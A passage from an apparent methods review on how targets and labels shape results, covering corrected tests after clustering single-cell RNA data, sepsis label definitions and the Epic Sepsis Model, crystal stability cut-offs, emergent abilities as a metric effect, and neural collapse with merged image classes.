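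With many genes, the artificial difference spreads across them. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 identical cells with five genes and split them into two clusters. All five genes appeared to differ between the clusters. They then followed the tutorial for Seurat, a popular analysis package, on 500 simulated datasets without groups, and again the p-values were too small. The package's individual functions are sound, but the tutorial uses the same counts for clustering and testing.

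### Tests that allow for the clustering

Zhang, Kamath and Tse (2019) proposed an early remedy. They cluster half of the cells and use the boundary between the clusters to label the other half. They then test each gene against a truncated normal distribution, to account for the boundary having separated the cells. In the example above, a gap of 1.6 would be expected under such a test, so it would not count as unusual. As Neufeld and colleagues point out, the method requires normally distributed data and clusters that a flat boundary can separate. It also bases the clusters on only half of the cells.

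Gao and colleagues use all of them. Their test works out how large the gap between two clusters would be if the true means were equal, considering only datasets in which the algorithm finds those same clusters. To identify these datasets, they move the two clusters together and apart along the line between their centres and determine at which distances the algorithm would still find them. In one illustration the centres are 4 units apart and the algorithm still finds the clusters at any distance of at least 2.8, so the test compares the observed gap only with gaps in that range.

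They tested the method on blood cells that other researchers had sorted into types before sequencing. Clustering divided 600 memory T cells, which are a single type as far as anyone knows, into three groups. An ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups, while the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the data contained 200 cells from each of three types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

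The test assumes normally distributed data and a known covariance, which describes how the genes vary together. Gao and colleagues estimated the covariance from 9,303 other memory T cells, but an analyst searching for unknown types has no such collection. The test can also miss real differences. On penguin measurements, it gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species. The test compares whole expression profiles, but a search for markers needs a test for each gene. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) provides one.

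Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, removed the need to know the covariance. In their simulations, an ordinary test wrongly found a difference in 85% to 100% of cases. Their test redraws the cells of both clusters at random with the same overall mean and covariance, and keeps the draws in which the algorithm returns the same clusters. It works with any clustering algorithm, but still assumes normally distributed data and needs more cells than variables. Its null hypothesis is that all cells in both clusters share one mean, so rejecting it shows that some cells differ in mean, but not that the algorithm drew the boundary in the right place.

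*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) corrects tests that compare clusters derived from a neural network's internal representation. One analysis tested 100 genes for every pair of clusters among low-risk cases in a gene-expression dataset. The table lists the totals for each number of clusters.

| Clusters | Gene tests | Significant, ordinary test | Significant, corrected test |
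|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 31 | 22 |
| 3 | 300 | 64 | 7 |
| 4 | 600 | 126 | 9 |

The correction removed less than a third of the findings when there were two clusters, but about nine in ten when there were three or four. Nobody knows which genes truly differ here, so some of the removed findings may have been real.

### Splitting each count

Neufeld and colleagues divide the counts instead of the cells. Their method in effect assigns each RNA molecule in the table at random to a training table or a test table. They cluster the cells with the training table and look for marker genes with the test table. Every cell appears in both tables, so each cell in the test table already has a cluster label that was assigned without using the test counts. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting independent events, the two tables are statistically independent and ordinary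 tests are valid.

Count splitting gave correct p-values in the Seurat simulation. Neufeld and colleagues also applied it to stem cells developing into heart muscle. Instead of clustering these cells, they estimated each cell's position along the path of development. Among 2,303 cells from before development began, using the same data twice produced false positives, while count splitting did not. On 10,000 cells that included the later stages, the two approaches identified largely the same genes as important. Using the same data twice therefore does the most harm when the real signal is weak, as it often is when someone claims a new subtype.

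Count splitting leaves less data for each step, which is a particular problem when the sequencing recorded few molecules per cell. It also assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, but real counts often vary more, which makes the two tables correlated. With an even split, Neufeld and colleagues' formula for this correlation simplifies to r/(r + 2), where r is the extra variance divided by the Poisson variance. The correlation is 0.33 when the two variances are equal and 0.83 when the extra variance is ten times as large. Most of their estimates of r for the stem cells were below 1.

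A later method, data thinning, can handle the extra variance, but the analyst has to know how large it is. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is circular, because the right value is the variance within each true group, and the purpose of clustering is to find those groups. An estimate from all cells together also includes the differences between groups, so it is too large. The two parts of the data are then correlated within each group, so an algorithm that wrongly splits a group produces false markers again.

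Some datasets contain more zero counts than a Poisson model predicts, which is a further difficulty. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) offers a test for this case and applies it to 3,994 blood cells whose types had been identified with another technology.

### Comparing with cells of a single type

In *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023) test the clusters before any search for marker genes. Their method starts with hierarchical clustering, which arranges the cells in a tree. At each branch, it fits a model of a single cell population, simulates cells from the model and checks whether clustering them produces an equally clear split. They applied it to published atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellum and found several cases of over-clustering, where an algorithm had divided one population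 into several. The result depends on how well the model describes a single population, and marker tests between the clusters that pass still use the same data twice, first to define the clusters and then to compare them.

To check marker tests, *ClusterDE* (2025) generates synthetic data with only one cell type but much the same gene correlations as the real data, then runs the same clustering and marker search on it. The number of apparent markers in the synthetic data indicates how many of the markers found in the real data to distrust. *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* uses artificial genes as the control.

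None of these methods can establish that a cluster is a cell type. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, warns that a valid comparison between selected clusters is not automatically a finding about the underlying biological groups. Suppose that cells vary smoothly from young to old and an algorithm splits them in the middle. The average cell differs between the two clusters, so a valid test should find a difference, even though a split anywhere else would have been equally justified.

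Over-clustering can also hide real effects. *Robust identification of perturbed cell types in single-cell RNA-seq data* simulates 4,000 cells of two types, both of which respond to a change in condition. As the number of k-means clusters rises, the measured response falls towards zero. With enough clusters, the algorithm can put affected and unaffected cells in different clusters, leaving no difference to measure within each one.

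### Cell fates under different pipelines

The tests above assume a single pipeline. Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment*, measured how often a cell's label changes between pipelines that fit the data about equally well. Each label is a fate, the mature state a cell appears to be developing towards. The main dataset contains 6,000 microglia, immune cells of the nervous system, from mice with healthy or injured spinal cords.

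The baseline pipeline selects 2,000 genes, reduces them to 30 variables and links each cell to 15 neighbours. It then assigns each cell a fate based on where random walks along these links tend to end. Bhupatiraju varied the settings and added a second algorithm, Palantir. A pipeline qualified if held-out genes changed as smoothly along its ordering of the cells as along the baseline's, within a tolerance based on differences between seeds. The table shows the share of cells to which at least one qualifying pipeline assigned a different fate from the baseline.

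| Qualifying pipelines | Cells whose fate changed |
|---|---|
| 24 versions of the first algorithm, one setting changed at a time | 3.8% |
| 12 versions of Palantir | 20.0% |
| 24 versions drawn from both algorithms | 17.3% |
| All 36 | 20.4% |
| First algorithm, settings changed in pairs | 52.6% |

Adding pipelines can never lower this share, so some of the rise from 3.8% to 20.4% could come from having more pipelines. Most of it doesn't, because the share is 17.3% even with the number of pipelines held at 24 (third row). But a large effect doesn't require a second algorithm. Changing two settings of the first algorithm at once affected over half of the cells, so the 3.8% figure is low mainly because the first search was narrow.

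The shares also count a cell if even one pipeline gives a different result. Within the first group of 24, no single version changed more than 218 of the 6,000 fates, and two versions differed on about 0.9% of cells on average. Reruns with a different seed differed on about 0.4%. On a dataset of blood-forming cells, the share from the first algorithm alone was 45.7%, but two versions differed on about 12.2% of cells on average and two seeds on about 12.0%, so most of the instability there would have appeared without any change of settings.

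Across the 24 versions, reported confidence varied far more than the fates did. One version with 50 neighbours reported high confidence for 2.5% of the microglia, and one with 6,000 genes did so for all of them. This wide variation did not occur in a second dataset, of bone marrow cells, where the fates were better separated.

The blood-forming cells carried genetic barcodes that their descendants inherited, so Bhupatiraju could compare predicted fates with what the descendants became. The predictions were wrong for 11.3% of the cells on which all qualifying pipelines agreed and 27.7% of the others. Agreement between pipelines therefore helps indicate how reliable a cell's predicted fate is, provided that the fates exist. In simulations where development never branched, the pipelines agreed on about 97% of cells, compared with 55% to 59% where it did branch. The algorithms still divided the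 cells in the unbranched simulations between two end states, all in a similar way, just as most algorithms would split the 200 normal draws near the middle.

### Binned and ranked gene activity

Two widely used models, scGPT (Cui and colleagues, 2024) and Geneformer (Theodoris and colleagues, 2023), learned from tens of millions of cells without cell-type labels. Much like HuBERT, both learned to fill in hidden parts of their training data, but the counts in each cell's data were simplified first.

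scGPT discretises them. Within each cell, it sorts the genes with non-zero counts into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of genes, and the network predicts the bin numbers of hidden genes. Doubling every count in a cell leaves the bins unchanged. This protects the model from differences in how thoroughly each cell was sequenced, but also removes any real difference in the total amount of RNA.

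Geneformer turns each cell into a ranked list of genes. It divides each gene's count by that gene's typical value across the training data, then sorts the genes from highest to lowest. The division moves genes that are active in almost every cell down the list. Some positions in the list are hidden, and the network predicts which genes belong there. The list records only the genes' order, so it is the same whether one gene is at ten times its typical level and the next at twice, or the first is only slightly ahead.

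Comparing the two finished models can't show how binning or ranking affects what they learn, because they also differ in architecture, training data and prediction task. Isolating that effect would require training the same network on the same cells with binned, ranked and unsimplified counts, using several seeds for each.

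## Sepsis and other labels made by cutting continuous measurements

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment improves survival, so many teams have trained models to warn of it. Hospital records have no definitive entry for who had sepsis or when it began, so researchers have to infer both from other entries. Unlike the gene counts in the previous section, which came from the cells alone, these labels depend partly on what doctors decided to do.

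### Computing a sepsis label

Sepsis-3, a consensus definition from 2016, requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) turns these conditions into rules that a computer can apply to hospital records.

The rules use treatment as evidence that staff suspected an infection. A patient qualifies if staff took a blood culture, which tests for bacteria, and started antibiotics no more than 24 hours before it or 72 hours after it. The patient must also get at least two doses within 96 hours, so a single preventive dose doesn't count. The time of suspicion is when staff took the culture or started the antibiotics, whichever came first.

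The SOFA score rates dysfunction in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 points by cutting continuous measurements into classes. For example, a patient with 101,000 platelets per microlitre of blood gets 1 point for clotting, and a patient with 99,000 gets 2. In Cohen and colleagues' main analysis, a patient counts as having sepsis if the total rises by at least two points between 24 hours before infection is suspected and 12 hours after.

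Suppose a patient gets antibiotics at 10:00, has a blood culture at 14:00 and has a two-point rise in SOFA score by 18:00. Sepsis-3 doesn't define the moment of onset, and published studies use three rules to set it. The table shows how an alarm at 12:00 would be scored under each rule.

| Onset rule | Onset | Alarm at 12:00 |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA rise | 18:00 | 6 hours early |
| Suspected infection | 10:00 | 2 hours late |
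| Whichever comes first | 10:00 | 2 hours late |

The first rule credits the model with a six-hour warning, although the doctors had started antibiotics two hours before the alarm.

Small changes in timing can remove the label. This patient would not have been labeled with sepsis if the culture had come 25 hours after the antibiotics, or if the SOFA rise had come at 23:00, 13 hours after the suspicion. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider window for the same definition, from 48 hours before the suspicion to 24 hours after, so the later SOFA rise would still count. The paper's description also reverses the other time limits, allowing 72 hours when antibiotics come first and 24 when the culture does. That may be a slip in the write-up, but anyone who copied it would get different labels.

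### Three onset rules and three models

Cohen and colleagues tested the three onset rules on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Under each rule, they trained boosted decision trees, a neural network for sequences (an LSTM) and a Cox survival model to produce an hourly risk score, looking six hours ahead. They compared the models by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

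The team excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care. The onset rule determined which patients these were, so the number of septic admissions ranged from 867 to 2,178 across the three rules. In a second analysis, they applied the strictest exclusion, from the "whichever comes first" rule, to all three. The table gives the AUROC from both analyses.

| Model | SOFA rise | Suspicion | Whichever first | SOFA rise, strict exclusion | Suspicion, strict exclusion |
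|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 | 0.832 | 0.851 |
| LSTM | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 | 0.796 | 0.805 |
| Cox model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.795 |

In the first three columns, changing the onset rule shifts a model's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06, and changing the model under a fixed rule shifts it by 0.025 to 0.05. The worst model under the suspicion rule, the Cox model, scores higher than the best model under "whichever comes first". A reader who found those two results in separate papers could easily conclude that the Cox model was better.

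The strict exclusion reverses the comparison. The onset rule accounts for only 1 to 2 points and the choice of model for about 5, and the boosted trees beat the Cox model whichever onset rule each one uses. Most of the apparent effect of the definition therefore came from which patients it left in the data. Patients who become septic soon after admission seem easier to predict, and "whichever comes first" removes more of them. This is still a consequence of target construction, but it doesn't mean the moment of suspicion is much easier to predict than the moment of organ failure.

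The three models ranked in the same order in every column. Changing the SOFA window made little difference to the scores, even though it changed the number of patients considerably. Accepting cultures of other body fluids lowered every score by 1 to 4 points. The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* explains why the effect of such a change is hard to predict. A broader definition gives the model more positive cases to learn from, but it may also add milder ones that are harder to tell from other intensive-care patients.

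### Doctors' suspicions in the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells medical-record software to a large share of American hospitals. The first version of its sepsis model was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its training cases from stays that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model with this target learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. Cases they missed count as negatives unless the hospital later billed them as sepsis.

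In 2021 a Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays, using clinical criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model sent alerts for 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Singh attributed the difference in AUROC to the different definitions of sepsis and its onset. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, also found higher pooled scores for models tested on diagnosis codes. It suggests that these codes are closer to what clinicians eventually confirm.

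Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team but not for ward staff. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's argument that the model would probably have found 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The researchers had reported the same 183 as a weakness, because they made up only 7% of the patients with sepsis. These cases show that the model sometimes flagged sepsis before doctors treated it, but a system that alerts on 18% of hospital stays would find some overlooked patients by chance.

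*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested more directly whether the model's scores reflected what doctors had already done. It used scores from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with only those from before the first such order. Among individual orders, excluding scores from after the blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53.

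The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, suspects that some of the model's input data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The model did use antibiotics as an input. But predictions from before the first order also come earlier and rely on less data, which would make them worse even if none of the inputs reflected clinician suspicion. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 9 points (from 0.60 to 0.51) compared with the Epic model's 15, so early timing could explain much of the drop. In a separate check, the Epic model did worse at every level of available data before the first order than before the sepsis criteria were met, although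 the gap narrowed as the data increased.

The scoring method may also have lowered the AUROC. Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by its highest score up to the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of the others stayed longer than 86 hours. If patients without sepsis were scored until discharge, they had many more chances to get a high score, which could push the AUROC below 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies use such patient-level scores, and that published AUROCs for the first version of Epic's model range from 0.47 to 0.83.

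The study therefore shows that the first version had little ability to identify septic patients before doctors acted, at least at this hospital. It is weaker evidence that the model relied on doctors' orders, although the training target and the use of antibiotics as an input make that likely.

Epic responded by citing studies of patient outcomes. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson cited 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Such results matter more to patients than AUROC. But the 44% comes from a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis from billing codes, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. If alerts lead staff to recognise more mild cases, the death rate among patients with a sepsis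 code falls even if no additional patient survives. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

### The second version and its new target

Epic released a second version in 2022, a set of boosted trees that each hospital can fit to its own patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that the company also changed the target to the international consensus definition of sepsis. By August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

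Wong and colleagues, again including Singh, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the site. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is strong evidence that the new version does more than react to those orders.

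How much the model would help is less clear. At an alert threshold that caught 60% of septic patients, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The analysis also left out 10% to 30% of septic visits because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the label requires. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change when the new version replaced the old.

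Dutta and colleagues avoided this last problem by running the new version at the nine hospitals of a northeastern US health system without showing its scores to clinicians. They trained it on Sepsis-3, then compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 visits. Besides AUROC, they report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged across alert thresholds. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of visits with sepsis, so the last column divides AUPRC by that share.

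| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC relative to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 times |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 times |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 times |

The model scores highest on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC and on SEP-1 by AUROC. Much of the AUPRC advantage arises because Sepsis-3 labels more than twice as many visits septic as SEP-1 does. Relative to random guessing, the model's AUPRC is better on SEP-1. A hospital that wants to improve its quality reports and a researcher who follows Sepsis-3 could reasonably judge the same scores differently.

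Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and reported no significant loss of accuracy before treatment. But they set the Sepsis-3 onset at the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, so their main analysis had already removed nearly all the scores from after those events, and removing them again could hardly change the result. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, which is not part of the Sepsis-3 onset rule, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues' result is better evidence because they moved the onset to the first order only for this test and ran both versions on the same patients.

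Even their test cannot fully separate sepsis from doctors' suspicion of it. Sepsis-3 requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody ever recognised counts as a negative, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. The new version can find patients before doctors treat them for sepsis, but these tests can't show whether it finds the ones doctors never treat. Testing that would require a target that doesn't depend on treatment, such as a later review of the records by several doctors.

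The label may also come too late to guide treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset at a balanced alert threshold. The patients and onset rules may differ, so we can't simply subtract one number from the other. But a model can warn doctors hours before the labeled onset and still be too late for many of them, who would already have started treatment.

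### A stability cut-off for new materials

A model can also predict a continuous quantity well but look bad when its predictions are cut into classes. Chemists use machine learning to search for new crystals because a model can estimate a crystal's energy much faster than a full quantum-mechanical calculation. A crystal is stable if no combination of competing materials with the same overall composition has lower energy. The energy above the hull measures how far a crystal's energy is above that of the lowest-energy combination, so it is positive for unstable crystals. Researchers shortlist the crystals for which the model predicts a value of zero or less.

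Consider two models and five invented crystals, with distances in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom:

| Crystal | True distance | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | −75 | −20 |
| 2 | 10 | −25 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | −15 | 25 |
| 4 | 30 | −5 | 55 |
| 5 | 200 | 165 | 400 |

Model P has a smaller average error than model Q, 35 against 51. But with a cut at zero, P calls four crystals stable when only one is, while Q identifies only that one. Q's largest error is on a crystal so unstable that the error doesn't change its label.

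Setting the cut-off at zero is also a choice. Diamond exists even though it is slightly less stable than graphite under everyday conditions, so a chemist looking for materials that can exist in practice might accept anything up to 50. With that cut-off, P gets all five crystals right and Q gets the fourth wrong. Which model is better depends on the cut-off, even though neither model's predictions have changed.

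*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, 2023) builds a benchmark around this decision, partly because a model that predicts formation energy well may still be poor at predicting stability. Formation energy compares a crystal with its pure elements, not with its competitors. The benchmark ranks thirteen models by F1, which combines the share of predicted-stable crystals that are stable with the share of stable crystals that the model finds. Universal interatomic potentials, which model the forces between atoms, ranked highest, with F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.82. The first 10,000 crystals that a model predicted to be stable contained up to six times as many stable crystals as a random selection. These measures suit someone choosing which crystals to study next, but they don't measure how accurate the predicted energies are far from the cut-off.

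### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The choice of cut can also change the apparent shape of progress. Around 2022, researchers described "emergent" abilities of language models, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small models seemed to lack completely and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how the ability is scored.

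Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or parts of words) long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰. Like the rule "A and B" in the first section, this score doesn't show partial success.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
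| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

If each row of this table represents a larger model than the row above, accuracy per token rises steadily with model size, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would usually score exactly zero. A larger test can reveal their occasional correct answers using the same metric.

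Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct them, instead of by exact match, improvement became smoother and more predictable. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in the performance of image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

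Exact match is still a reasonable measure. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is of little use to someone who needs the correct answer, and for that person the table's last column shows a real and rapid change in usefulness. The argument is about whether the model itself changed abruptly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even on continuous metrics. So a smooth metric does not guarantee a smooth curve, and at least some of these abilities seem to begin at a particular point in training.

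Accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.05. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model has doubled the probability of the right answer, but its score on the question drops from 1 to 0. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires knowing how the probabilities of the particular wrong options change with scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examined this problem and found that each step from the raw probability of the right answer to the final accuracy weakened the relationship with scale.

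Chance differences between training runs can also produce a jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks with many random seeds. Performance improved steadily with size for some seeds and suddenly for others, because runs tended to end up either good or bad at the task, with few in between. The share of successful runs changed gradually. Developers usually train a large language model only once at each size, so an ability could appear suddenly in a single series of models even if the chance of learning it rose gradually.

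## Image classes merged before training

Image researchers can merge "airplane" and "dog" into one class, train a network on the merged classes, and then use the original labels to check whether the network still separates airplanes from dogs. Sepsis researchers have no better label to use for checking what a model missed.

### Neural collapse

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of activations in its last hidden layer, and a linear output layer picks the class from them. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image datasets. They kept training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, because log loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident. In this late phase they observed four changes, which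 they call neural collapse:

- The activations of all images in a class converge on the class average.
- The class averages move to equal distances from the overall average and as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1).
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's decision becomes the same as picking the nearest class average.

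If the first change were complete, an airplane and a dog with the same label would produce identical activations, and no probe on the last layer could separate them. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), the collapsed arrangement gives the lowest possible log loss when classes are equally common, but ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

Collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them in the 2020 experiments was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits (MNIST) but above 1 for ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse seen on training images did not carry over to new ones.

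### Recovering the merged classes

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested what remains after collapse. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs without regard to meaning: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the five merged classes until its activations had collapsed into five clusters. They then tried to recover the ten original classes in three steps:

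1. Within each merged class, they reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together.
2. They used k-means to split these points into two clusters.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict the clusters from the activations, and tested it on new images with the original ten labels.

The classifier got more than 93% of the images right, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes. Yang and colleagues had to specify that each merged class had two parts, and they matched clusters to class names afterwards by keeping the best assignment. But neither the network's training nor the clustering used the original labels. This makes the result stronger than one from an ordinary probe, which is trained on the labels it is meant to predict and may pick out a distinction that is barely noticeable in the activations.

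The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. The activations had formed ten groups early in training and moved towards five only later. When the team instead split every class at random into two, giving 20 labels, the activations again started to form ten groups, and traces of these remained at the end.

A probe can recover the original classes despite collapse because collapse is measured relative to the distance between merged classes. Suppose the centres of two merged classes are 100 units apart. Within each merged class, the two original classes lie 0.5 units on either side of the centre, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 along that line. The variance within a merged class is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26, and the variance between the two merged classes is 50² = 2,500. Their ratio is about 0.0001, as low as for MNIST. Yet the airplanes and dogs are ten standard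 deviations apart, so a linear probe can separate them almost perfectly by giving that small difference a large weight. The difference would disappear only if collapse were complete.

Yang and colleagues found this fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design. The strength of the structure depended on the training settings. A more recent example is *BioCLIP 2* (2025), a model that learns to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. Its activations preserve differences in appearance within a species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species.

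### Merging similar or dissimilar classes

Most real labels group things that are more alike than those in "airplane or dog". CIFAR-100, for example, has 100 classes in 20 official groups, such as aquatic mammals. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the official groups, it mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but distinguished bicycles from buses and trains. A network trained on random groups of the same classes separated the original classes much better.

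Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, confirmed this on larger photographs. They trained networks on 13 broad classes, each combining four ImageNet classes, and clustered the activations within each broad class. The clusters matched the original classes only weakly when the broad classes were natural categories, and much better when the researchers shuffled the original classes among them.

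This is probably because no single visual feature distinguishes airplanes and dogs from everything else, so the network has to recognise each separately to predict their shared label. For a natural category, it can often rely on a feature that all members share.

Two mathematical results fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues proved, for a small network, that clusters with the same label stay apart in the hidden layer. Their proof assumes that the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, so the merged clusters have nothing in common. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) assume instead that all members of a broad class share a common feature and that each of its k subclasses adds a feature of its own. Each subclass feature then occurs in only about one in k of the broad class's images, and the network's response to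 it grows about k times more slowly than its response to the common feature. The common feature soon brings the loss close to zero, and learning almost stops before the network can detect the subclass features well. The network then fails on images without the common feature, such as a close-up of a cat's fur that doesn't show the ears. Training on the subclasses avoids this, because both features are equally frequent within each subclass.

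Even where the merged classes can be recovered on average, individual clusters may not be reliable. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network from different seeds and found that the clusters matched the original classes about equally well each time, but in most layers, different images were grouped together in each run. The main exception was the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled classes. A researcher who finds an unexpected subgroup in one network's activations should therefore check whether it reappears with another seed.

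### Fine labels in pretraining

If coarse labels leave some features unlearned, networks pretrained on finer labels should do better on later tasks. Hong and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000-class version. An earlier version of their paper, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), reports 82.5% accuracy after pretraining on the 21,843 finest labels, and lower accuracy with coarser ones. With around 1,000 pretraining classes, accuracy was close to that of a network trained only on the smaller dataset, so most of the benefit of the extra images depended on their labels being detailed enough.

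In a second experiment, more detailed pretraining labels helped only up to a point. The final task was to sort iNaturalist photographs of living things into 11 broad groups, and errors fell as the number of pretraining classes rose towards 1,000, then increased again. Labels based on biological classification worked best and random labels worst. Hong and colleagues also used k-means clusters of another network's features as labels, much like the cluster targets in speech. Errors were lower when each cluster stayed within one of the 11 groups than when clusters could cross between them.

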